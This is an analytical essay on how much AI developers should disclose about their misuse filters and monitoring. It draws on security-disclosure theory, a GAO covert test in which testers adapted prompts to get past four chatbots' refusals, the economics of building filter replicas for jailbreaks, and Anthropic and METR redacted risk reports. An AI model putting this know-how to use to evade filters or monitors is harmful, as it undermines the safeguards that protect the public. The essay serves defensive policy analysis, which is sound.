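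Hall and colleagues give an example in which disclosure helped even though nobody found a fix. Companies and public bodies used to publish "anonymised" records of people's census answers, film viewing and education. From the late 1990s, researchers repeatedly showed that they could identify individuals in such data. No technique has since provided perfect anonymity, but organisations now seem less willing to publish sensitive data. The research also led to differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what a dataset reveals about any one person. Publicly demonstrating that a filter fails could help in the same way if it persuaded a developer to stop depending on that filter alone, although, as with the published records, it couldn't take back harmful answers the model had already given.

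Shevlane and Dafoe also doubt that sharing knowledge of a defence is harmless. Someone who has a detector can use it to practise evasion. The team behind Grover, a 2019 model that wrote fake news, kept only the articles that got past the team's own detector. These articles were harder to detect, unless the detector was trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe treat this as a reason not to give everyone the detector. Their reasoning applies directly to releasing a guard model's weights, but much less to publishing a description of how the developer trained the guard.

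Finally, secrecy can make a company careless. Schneier argues that software firms don't spend time and money on flaws that nobody knows about. BlackBerry Cylance fits this view, since it announced changes to its antivirus model within days of Skylight Cyber's public bypass. A company with its own strong reasons to fix a filter needs less public pressure, and Anthropic's decision to hold back new models until its filters improve suggests that it has such reasons. Outsiders can't easily tell which companies have them, which is a reason to want more disclosure.

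Software provides some evidence of how these effects balance. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws that became fully public with flaws whose details reached only a limited group. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and further, and raised the risk of a first attack. A London School of Economics summary, apparently of the same study, adds that the total number of attacks was about the same. Attacks started sooner after full disclosure but also ended sooner, which the researchers attribute to faster countermeasures. If countermeasures for AI filters are only partial, full disclosure could make attacks start sooner without making them end sooner.

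### When disclosure helps, according to Swire

Peter Swire, a law professor and former White House privacy adviser, developed his 2001 draft into an article that tries to settle when each side is right. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises it. Swire asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, and names the four combinations after the settings where they are typical:

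| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

The position of a minefield should stay secret, because publishing it would guide the enemy and teach the army nothing. Open-source programmers assume that their code should be public. Swire thinks they are often right, but only if disclosure gives attackers little help, improves the design and spreads good defences to other people.

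According to Swire, disclosure helps defenders most when many separate users need the information, when nobody can send it only to friendly users, and when no central authority can make them act on it. An open guard model that thousands of companies run fits this description well. Its developer doesn't know who all the users are and can't force them to update, so a public warning may be the only way to reach them. By contrast, a single company runs a hosted filter, knows which staff need to hear about a flaw, and can order a repair. On these conditions alone, disclosure would probably help a hosted filter's defenders less, as it would for an army base, than it helps defenders of open-source software.

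Swire's other main condition, however, weakens the case for secrecy, because secrecy works best against an attacker's first attempt. An intruder who survives a fall into a hidden pit will avoid it next time and can tell others where it is. Hidden tricks in firewalls and mass-market software don't stay hidden for long because attackers can try repeatedly with little effort, as they can with chatbots.

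But some defences remain hidden after they have worked. Swire contrasts the pit with a concealed camera, which an intruder can pass many times without noticing. A filter that refuses a request is like the pit, because the attacker sees the refusal and can try something else. Monitoring after the conversation is more like the camera, because the attacker may receive an ordinary answer and learn nothing about what the developer recorded or which pattern triggered an alert. A ban reveals something, but it often comes long after the messages that caused it. The details of account monitoring are therefore likely to stay secret longer than the behaviour of a filter whose decisions are visible on every request.

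Replicas affect the number of attempts an attacker gets. In a mailing-list exchange quoted by Aitel (2004) in *Re: Security & Obscurity*, Swire responded to the objection that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary and so never needs more than one copy. He replied that this isn't true of software on someone else's system, where access may not be continuous. The objection applies to Cylance's product, which ran on customers' computers, while Swire's reply applies to a hosted filter. A good replica of a hosted filter gives the attacker a private copy and unlimited tries, as the objection assumed. If the replica is poor, the attacker still has to test whatever they learn from it on the real system.

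How long a secret lasts also depends on how much attackers learn from each attempt (L in Swire's model). Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) objects that L is hard to estimate and that a defender who underestimates it will make bad decisions, for example by assuming that attackers need weeks for something they can do in a day. Swire agreed in a comment on the post. A developer of AI filters can at least measure L for its own product by giving testers a fixed number of attempts and recording how much their success rate improves.

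In the same exchange, Shostack argued that attackers don't need complete information about a target, only enough to get in. Swire replied that if this is right, attackers already know more of what they need than defenders might hope, and there is less reason to withhold the rest. Shostack's point applies to someone who wants one harmful answer from a chatbot, because they need to find only one gap in its safeguards.

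### An experiment with one hidden fact

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Lucas Fenaux and two colleagues, measures the value of a single secret, which is whether an image classifier is "defended", meaning built to resist images with tiny, deliberate alterations. The team tested nine attacks using 181 models, 92 of them ordinary and 89 defended. The attacker prepares each altered image on a stand-in model and then submits it to the target.

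These are the average error rates on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, as Fenaux and colleagues report them in a shorter version of the paper:

| Attacker's stand-in | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 57.4% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 31.3% | 32.3% |

Attackers do better when their stand-in matches the target. The error rates include mistakes the models make without any attack, which were 24.2% of images for undefended targets and 28.3% for defended ones. Even with a matching stand-in, the nine attacks raised the error rate on defended targets by an average of only about four percentage points, though the strongest raised it by about eight.

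The table can be treated as a game in which the attacker wants a high error rate and the developer wants a low one. Suppose the developer reveals whether it defends its model. If it doesn't, the attacker uses an undefended stand-in and the error rate is 57.4%. If it does, the attacker uses a defended stand-in and the error rate is 32.3%. The developer therefore defends the model.

Now suppose the developer hides its choice and leaves the model undefended with probability q. The attacker can expect these error rates:

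- with an undefended stand-in, 57.4q + 30.0(1 − q)
- with a defended stand-in, 31.3q + 32.3(1 − q)

The developer does best by making the two equal, so that the attacker gains nothing by favouring either. They are equal when 28.4q = 2.3, or q ≈ 0.08, and the error rate is then about 32.2%. Hiding the choice lowers the error rate by 0.08 percentage points, or about four of the 5,000 images the team used.

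Even this small gain depends on leaving the model undefended 8% of the time. A developer that always defends its model gains nothing from secrecy against an attacker who expects the defense. It does gain if the attacker wrongly uses an undefended stand-in, because the error rate is then 30.0% instead of 32.3%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, the same calculation with the average error rates gives no gain, because defending is the developer's best choice whatever the attacker does.

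Fenaux and colleagues solved the game separately for each attack and found somewhat larger effects. Revealing the choice helped the attacker by an average of 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 points on ImageNet, excluding the attacks for which it made no difference (four of nine on CIFAR-10 and three of nine on ImageNet). Across all nine attacks, the averages were about 0.25 and 0.22 points. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, the gain was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

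The team presents this result as an indicator of a general trade-off between openness about AI systems and security. The direction of the effect is credible, but the effect is so small that it gives little reason to keep a safeguard secret. A chatbot's developer couldn't hide the existence of a defence anyway, because users can infer it from any refusal.

The experiments also give little support for hiding a defence's design. Defended stand-ins worked better than undefended ones against defended targets, even when the stand-in and target had different defences. An attacker who knew only that a defence existed, not how it worked, could still get much of this benefit.

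### Rules that people have to guess

In the image experiment, everyone who changes an input is an attacker. Ordinary users also adapt to a filter, for instance by rewording a request after a refusal, and a secret rule makes this harder for them. Hall and colleagues describe a related problem with openness, for which they find no equivalent in software security. Once people know that a measure determines an important decision, they aim for the measure, and it stops being a good guide. This is Goodhart's law, and it gives a developer a reason to hide how its filter scores requests.

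Strategic classification, a branch of machine-learning theory, models this situation. People can spend effort or money to change how they appear to a classifier, and its owner anticipates this when choosing the rule. Most early work assumed that everyone knows the rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) instead studies people who have to estimate the rule and adapt to their estimate. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the extra classification error that results from keeping the rule secret, and gives conditions under which it is positive, meaning that the owner would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

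An invented example shows how secrecy can backfire. A lender wants to approve everyone whose true score is at least 60, but knows that any applicant can add up to 10 points by tidying their paperwork. If the rule is public, the lender can require 70 and make every decision correctly, because applicants with true scores from 60 to 69 will tidy enough to pass and those below 60 can't reach 70.

Now the lender keeps the requirement secret, and applicants guess that it is 65. Those with true scores from 60 to 64 raise them to 65, and those with true scores from 65 to 69 leave theirs unchanged because they expect to pass. The lender rejects both groups, although everyone in them is qualified. Secrecy therefore causes harm without keeping out any more unqualified applicants, because the public rule already kept them all out.

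Something similar may happen to security professionals who state their authorisation to get a request approved. In the study by Campbell and colleagues, doing so made refusal more likely. An attacker with many accounts or a replica can correct a wrong guess by experimenting, but someone who needs help during a working day may give up.

Revealing part of a rule can sometimes work better than revealing all or none of it. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) assume that people start with shared beliefs about which rules the owner might be using. The owner can truthfully rule some of these out without revealing the actual rule. They show that this can make the classifier more accurate even though it makes manipulation easier, because better-informed people adapt in ways the owner can predict. In the lending example, it might be enough to announce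 that the requirement isn't below 70. Working out how much to reveal is difficult in general.

These results apply only loosely to filters for dangerous requests. The simplest version of the theory counts all mistakes equally, so wrongly refusing a homework question matters as much as wrongly answering a question about a pathogen. A developer that considers one dangerous answer worse than thousands of needless refusals could reasonably keep its filter secret even if secrecy added many mistakes overall. The lender could also predict exactly how far applicants would go to qualify, but nobody can set a similar limit on how an attacker might phrase a request. The theory is most useful where a filter affects many honest users and a single missed request does limited damage, as in much routine cybersecurity work.

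### Covert tests of four chatbots

Keeping a safeguard's design secret matters less if attackers can get what they want without knowing the design. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its report on the tests, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is dated October 16 and was released on November 18. GAO asked two of the chatbots about a bombing and the other two about an attack on the electrical grid. All four produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, each in under 12 hours.

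At some point, each chatbot's developer or filters refused requests, removed information or suspended an account, but GAO got past these obstacles with what it describes as common techniques. GAO's summary of *Artificial Intelligence* adds that the information wasn't new. The chatbots assembled it within hours, while a person might have needed weeks or months.

Brinsa (2026) writes in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a consultant's commentary on the full report, that the testers started with little. They used individual subscriber accounts and posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. The prompts they had prepared from published sources failed on all four chatbots, and they succeeded only after adapting them to the chatbots' replies. Each test took less than half of the 24 working hours they had allowed.

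These tests have limits. GAO ran one test per chatbot and didn't disclose which result belonged to which company. It checked parts of the plans with experts but didn't carry any of them out, and one plan named a convention centre on a date with no event. OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies and found three that fell short of its current policy, although a series of acceptable replies can add up to a harmful plan. All the companies have changed their products since the spring. The general finding is less likely to be out of date, since GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) had already concluded that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse.

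Neither of GAO's scenarios involved the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers target, so the tests provide little evidence about the filters that developers have worked hardest to strengthen.

Whether a replica is worth building depends on how long a direct attack takes and how many times the attacker needs to succeed. Let B be the hours needed to build the replica, d the hours per success by direct use, and r the hours per success with the replica's help, including attempts that fail to transfer. If r is less than d, the replica saves time once the number of successes exceeds

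B / (d − r).

Suppose a replica takes 60 hours to build and cuts the time for each successful attack to 4 hours. If a direct attack takes 12 hours, the replica saves time overall from the eighth success. If a direct attack takes 30 hours, which is how long it took to find the one high-risk weakness in Anthropic's probe-and-classifier design, the replica saves time from the third. For an attacker who needs only one success, the replica saves time only if a direct attack would take more than 64 hours. Bans and fees favour the replica because they make direct attacks less attractive. A universal jailbreak favours a direct attack because one success then answers many questions.

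GAO didn't compare its testers with others who knew the filters' designs, so its tests don't show how much the companies' secrecy slowed the testers down. But on the subjects tested, a leaked design or a perfect replica could have saved them at most 12 hours per chatbot.

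## Which safeguard details to publish, and to whom

A developer can give an auditor or a government tester the full details of a safeguard and give the public a summary, an arrangement known as graded disclosure. Some developers already do this when they report on the risks of their models.

### Anthropic's redacted risk reports

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months. It may remove text to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or someone's privacy, and it doesn't rule out other reasons. It promises to disclose every cut and aims to explain each one briefly, though it warns that many explanations will be "very high-level".

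A vague explanation for a cut doesn't tell readers whether it was made for public safety, to keep information from attackers, or for intellectual property, to keep it from competitors. An intellectual property cut may have nothing to do with misuse. A filter's training method could be cut for either reason. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) cut commercially sensitive text only where the public benefit didn't justify revealing it. The current policy has no such condition for the company's own cuts, but it asks outside reviewers to judge whether the balance is reasonable.

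People inside Anthropic see much more. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and everyone with regular clearance gets a version with minimal redactions. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out the company's safety goals, goes unredacted to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Anthropic redacted the public version partly to avoid revealing too much about its current protections to attackers.

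The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes an entry that reads only "Appendix redacted", so readers can't tell whether the missing pages concern filters, computer security or something else. A plain title would have fixed this with little downside. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section called "Redaction scope and transparency" among the changes to company policy since the previous report. It also has a long public appendix on how Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of its models, with subsections on tests of that monitoring and on its limitations.

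The August report also disclosed a serious failure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Nobody could have discovered this by building a replica, because the filter itself wasn't at fault. Anthropic had closed the gap months before August, so the public could learn a good deal from the disclosure about how the company runs its safeguards without attackers gaining anything they could still use.

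### What METR could see, and what it could publish

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. The terms of its reviews changed from one to the next in autumn 2026.

| METR's work | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit METR's summary |
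| Review of the August report's misalignment section, October | The internal version of the report | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| Assessment of AI-driven research, November | The private report, internal data and interviews with researchers | Could redact non-public information |

METR (2026) states the September terms at the top of its summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses Anthropic's veto and adds that the company made no redactions. METR made small changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not change its conclusions.

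METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the hardest test of graded disclosure so far. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it could share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the information could help other developers go faster. METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even so, METR found some of the cuts hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

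The assessment also showed that wording, as well as redaction, can make a public report less informative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below a factor of two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

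The public sentence may well have been true, but it sounded more certain than the private one. A reviewer who checks only the blacked-out passages would miss this, so someone has to compare the two versions sentence by sentence, including passages with no visible redactions. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

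These reviews cover research automation and misalignment, but not the report's section on chemical and biological weapons, where the filters matter most and the contractor gap appears. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge the conclusions. A heavily redacted account of the biology filters on a less capable model wouldn't by itself require a review. The trust can ask for one at any time, but hadn't done so for the August report when it came out, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

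### What government testers get

In September 2025 Anthropic described what it had given two of the outside organisations that test its models, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI): versions of its models with and without safeguards, its classifiers' scores, details of the safeguards' architecture, known vulnerabilities, and fine-grained descriptions of what the filters should block. That is most of what someone building a replica would want. The testers found several weaknesses, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching a single flaw.

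OpenAI published a similar account the same month. It had let the UK institute test its safeguards against biological misuse, and had given the testers non-public information about the safeguards' design and access to the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. Both companies wrote their own accounts and chose what to include. The accounts are still some of the best evidence that the middle tier of disclosure is useful, because the testers found flaws that the developers could fix before anyone published the details.

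Testers can have access to a model without seeing the details of its safeguards. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that in May the US government announced agreements to evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. A tester who gets only early access to the finished product, with its filters on, has the same black-box view as a customer. To judge a safeguard properly, the tester also needs the filter's scores and rules, and a version of the model with the filter off.

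Governments also withhold details about AI testing. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that officials went through a model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. The secrecy is also a problem for ordinary readers, because "the model passed" means very little if nobody outside knows what the test consists of.

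### What the law requires, and which cuts it allows

Three sets of rules apply to the largest developers, or soon will.

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet the AI Act's obligations for the most capable models. The code's safety chapter calls for two versions of each model report. The AI Office, which enforces these rules within the European Commission, receives the full report with only the redactions that national security law requires. The public gets a summary of the risk assessment and safeguards where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. From this summary, the developer may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine the safeguards.

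Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. About every three months, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models.

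New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. Amendments in early 2026 brought it close to California's law, including on what developers publish and what they may leave out.

None of these rules requires a developer to publish a filter's threshold, weights or full instructions, and a fairly general description can meet the minimum they set. They differ most in who sees the rest. The EU's AI Office routinely gets the unredacted report, whereas California relies mainly on the developer to keep it.

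Developers have responded with additional documents, but these don't make the reader's job easier. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under the EU's AI Act and overlaps with its existing Preparedness Framework, but the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also has a compliance framework separate from its scaling policy.

The newest oversight in the US is voluntary. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, as part of an accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The auditors' value will depend on terms like those METR negotiated, above all whether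 they can see the actual filters and tell the public what they were refused.

### Four questions about each detail

The laws leave developers to decide most of this for themselves. For any single detail, four questions help:

- How much does it help the public judge the safeguard?
- How much does it improve a replica, or help an attacker in some other way?
- Could an attacker learn it anyway?
- How quickly could the developer change it if it became known?

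The last three combine by multiplication. Let h be the help that a detail gives each week to an attacker who lacks it, k the chance that the attacker would learn it anyway, and t the number of weeks before the developer can make it useless. The cost of publishing is then roughly

h × (1 − k) × t.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the list of blocked topics has h = 1, k = 0.95 and t = 100, because the topics hardly ever change. The harm from publishing it is then 5. For an unrepaired flaw with h = 10, k = 0.2 and t = 3, the harm is 24. Once the developer repairs the flaw, t and the harm both fall to zero, at least if the repair also covers similar attacks. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real filter, and the formula ignores combinations, because two details that are harmless separately can be revealing together. Still, it shows why a detail that is very useful to attackers may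 be safe to publish if a dozen refusals would reveal it or it is already out of date.

A developer can measure part of h directly by giving one team the draft report and another team the same draft plus the detail it is unsure about publishing. Both teams build replicas, and the developer compares how many of their attacks work on the real filter. If each team tries 400 attacks, and 18% succeed with the detail and 12% without it, the gap is about 2.4 times its standard error. With only two teams, the gap could reflect who was on them, so a careful developer would repeat the exercise.

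The next table applies the four questions to twelve details. The ratings are judgements, based where possible on the experiments with replicas and transfer.

| Detail | Helps the public judge | Helps an attacker | Learnable anyway? | Time to change | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of each layer | A lot | Little | Mostly | Months | Public |
| Broad blocked topics | A lot | Little | Yes | Rarely changes | Public |
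| Overall test results, with the method | A lot | Very little | Partly | Not applicable | Public |
| Results by type of attack | Some | Quite a lot | Slowly | Weeks | Auditors; the worst result, unnamed, to the public |
| Red-team hours and testers' access | A lot | Almost nothing | No | Not applicable | Public |
| Repaired weaknesses | A lot | Little | Sometimes | Already changed | Public, after a check for similar flaws |
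| Open weaknesses | A lot | A great deal | Sometimes | Days to weeks | Auditors; their number and severity to the public |
| Threshold | Little | Little to some | Roughly | A moment, but with more false alarms | Auditors; the refusal rate to the public |
| Training data | Some | A lot | Hardly | Weeks or more | A sample to auditors; general sources to the public |
| Full filter instructions | Some | Quite a lot | Main rules only | Weeks | Auditors; clear examples to the public |
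| Triggers for account review | Little | A lot | Slowly | Days | Auditors |
| Weights | Very little | A great deal | No | Weeks, and many flaws survive | Developer; auditors test on its premises |

There is little reason to hide the existence of a filter that responds visibly, since Hackett and Garraghan could detect one with 40 prompts. The decision is harder for monitoring that leaves no trace in the reply. Still, a developer loses little by telling the public that it reviews accounts, and may deter some people, as long as it doesn't reveal what triggers a review.

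The number of red-team hours is perhaps the most underrated item in the table. It is nearly useless to an attacker, but readers need it to interpret a report that testers found no universal jailbreak. If testers find one every T hours on average, the chance that they find none in h hours is exp(−h/T), which falls to 5% when h is about 3T. A developer whose testers found nothing in 40 hours can therefore be 95% confident only that such a jailbreak takes them more than 13 hours on average. If they found nothing in 4,000 hours, the figure is about 1,300. The calculation assumes that the testers keep trying new ideas at a steady rate and are about as skilled as real attackers, so the developer should also publish who they were and what they knew about the filter.

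Test results need more care because a breakdown of success rates by type of attack shows an attacker where to start, while an overall rate does not. But publishing only the overall rate can hide one type of attack that succeeds very often. A developer can publish the highest success rate without naming the type of attack, and tell auditors which type it is.

A filter's refusal rate, such as 0.06% of ordinary traffic, is more useful to customers than a threshold score of 0.62 because it lets them know what to expect. Publishing the rate helps a copier match the filter's strictness, but that drawback seems acceptable because the rate doesn't reveal which requests the filter refuses.

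Whether to publish full instructions is the most debatable decision in the table. Anthropic has published the rules from its classifier experiments, and there is no public sign that attackers gained much from them. Researchers who work with pathogens or malware also have a fair claim to know roughly what is allowed. A sensible compromise is to publish clear cases of what is allowed and what is prohibited, especially the former, but withhold rulings on borderline cases, because those would help people improve a replica where other documents don't settle the answer.

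Some public commitments can be verified without publishing any of the safeguard's settings. In its scaling policy, for example, Anthropic promises to keep classifiers "at least as robust as" its first Constitutional Classifiers. An auditor can check that by running the old and new filters on the same attacks, and the public can learn the result.

### One description in three versions

An invented developer has written this description of its biology filter for its own staff:

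> The filter checks every prompt and answer. It blocks at a score of 0.62, or 0.48 for accounts with a low trust rating. Its instructions list 140 forbidden and 210 allowed subjects. We trained it on 900,000 synthetic examples and 12,000 attacks from our logs. In April, 30 outside testers who knew the design spent 2,100 hours on it. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find three narrower weaknesses. We have repaired two and expect to repair the third by May 20. Ticket 31 describes the third and includes a working attack. In automated tests, 6% of all attacks got through. For type F attacks, 19% got through, the highest rate of the eight types. The filter refuses 0.06% of ordinary traffic.

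The auditors' version keeps nearly all of this and comes with the full instructions. It replaces the sentences on training data and the open weakness:

> We trained the filter on 900,000 synthetic examples and 12,000 attacks from our logs. You can read any of the synthetic examples, and 500 of the logged attacks with personal details removed. Ticket 31 describes a weakness we rate as moderate and expect to repair by May 20. The ticket omits the working attack, but our staff will run it for you on our machines.

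The public version is shorter:

> A separate filter checks every prompt and answer for help with biological weapons, and it is stricter for some accounts. In April, 30 outside testers who knew the design spent 2,100 hours on it. They found no method that works on most questions, but they did find three narrower weaknesses, two of which we have repaired. We rate the third as moderate and will describe it after we repair it. In automated tests of eight attack types, 6% of all attacks got through, as did 19% of attacks of the most successful type. The filter refuses 0.06% of ordinary traffic. For public safety, we have left out the filter's settings, instructions and training examples, the name of the most successful attack type, and the details of the unrepaired weakness. Our auditor has seen all five and has published its opinion on whether we should have left them out.

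| What the developer cut | From which version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both thresholds | Public | The refusal rate is more informative, and the gap between the two would show how much a trusted account is worth to an attacker |
| Subject lists | Public | The borderline entries would improve a replica |
| Size and sources of the training data | Public | They say little about quality, and they would help a copier plan |
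| Personal details in logged attacks | Auditors and public | Privacy |
| Working attack in ticket 31 | Auditors and public | A demonstration is enough to judge severity, and each extra copy could leak |
| Name of attack type F | Public | It would tell attackers where to start |
| Repair date | Public | It would tell attackers how long they have |

The 19% figure is the one a company would most like to remove, but it stays because removing it would protect very little besides the company's reputation. The open weakness also stays, in outline. Attackers already assume that every filter has weaknesses, so learning that this one has a weakness of moderate severity barely helps them, but it does help customers decide how far to rely on the filter.

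The auditors' version is deliberately close to the original. Anthropic's policy is even stricter about cuts. It allows them in the copy for external reviewers only where the law forbids sharing or where sharing would endanger the company's legal rights, and it specifically excludes cuts made just to reduce the risk of a leak. However, its reviewers get a risk report, which wouldn't normally contain a working attack.

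### Whether readers can trust what remains

A company with a weak safeguard can withhold embarrassing details by calling them sensitive. Neither the four questions nor the law can prevent this on its own, because the company applies them to its own text. A useful rule is to withhold details of how a safeguard works but publish the results showing how well it works. If results are missing, readers then have grounds to ask why.

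Saying specifically what was left out of a report also makes it harder to use omissions to hide something. When a reader asked what METR had left out of its public report on GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, listed further details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report to OpenAI, and said none of it had affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says more briefly that, apart from what the text notes, none of the companies' redacted information was important to the conclusions. Both statements are quick to write and tell readers whether the missing parts matter.

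A reviewer who has seen the full text can also judge the redactions. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers address the scope of the redactions, whether the stated reasons hold up, whether the balance with the public interest is reasonable, and whether any redaction bears on a disagreement between reviewer and company. They must keep confidential details private but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism. For its review of the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the unredacted text and discussed the redactions. By contrast, for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February report, METR drew on five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions, but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence.

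Keeping the reviewer independent is harder. Anthropic didn't pay METR for the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, but METR acknowledges on its website that the companies it assesses give it the model access and tokens it needs for its research. A company that dislikes a review can decline to invite the reviewer again, and this can influence what an evaluator writes even if no one makes a threat. The auditors under the White House accord may face more pressure, since the companies hire them.

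METR's November work is some evidence that evaluators can resist such pressure. METR criticised Anthropic's wording and thought a warning threshold might have been crossed when the company had concluded otherwise. But one frank review doesn't show that the next evaluator will be as frank, and an evaluator with fewer other partners could find it harder. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar firms, and it requires the trust to approve each choice. These conditions are sensible, but the company wrote them and can change them. Government testers depend less on any one developer, and if a regulator chose the auditor, the auditor wouldn't need the developer to invite it back.

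The public can't check a reviewer's summary, even if the reviewer is honest. According to Brinsa, METR conceded in November that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to verify, but defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive. That defence has some force for details about research speed, where the concern is competitors, but it is much weaker for test results on a biology filter, which would help a competitor very little.

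Developers could make a summary partly checkable later by publishing a hash of the full text alongside it. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing one word of the file produces a completely different string. If the developer later releases the text, or a court obtains it, anyone with the text can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has rewritten it since. The developer should add a long random string to the file before computing the hash, so that outsiders can't test guesses about a short passage. If it hashes each redacted passage separately, it could release the passages one by one as they go out of date.

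A hash proves only that the text is the same, not that it is true. Old details can also remain useful to attackers because many weaknesses survive retraining, so a developer should test the old attacks on its current filter before releasing those details. But if a developer expects readers to see the full text eventually, it has a reason to summarize it accurately. California already requires large developers to keep the unredacted versions of these documents for five years, so a hash would add almost nothing to their costs.
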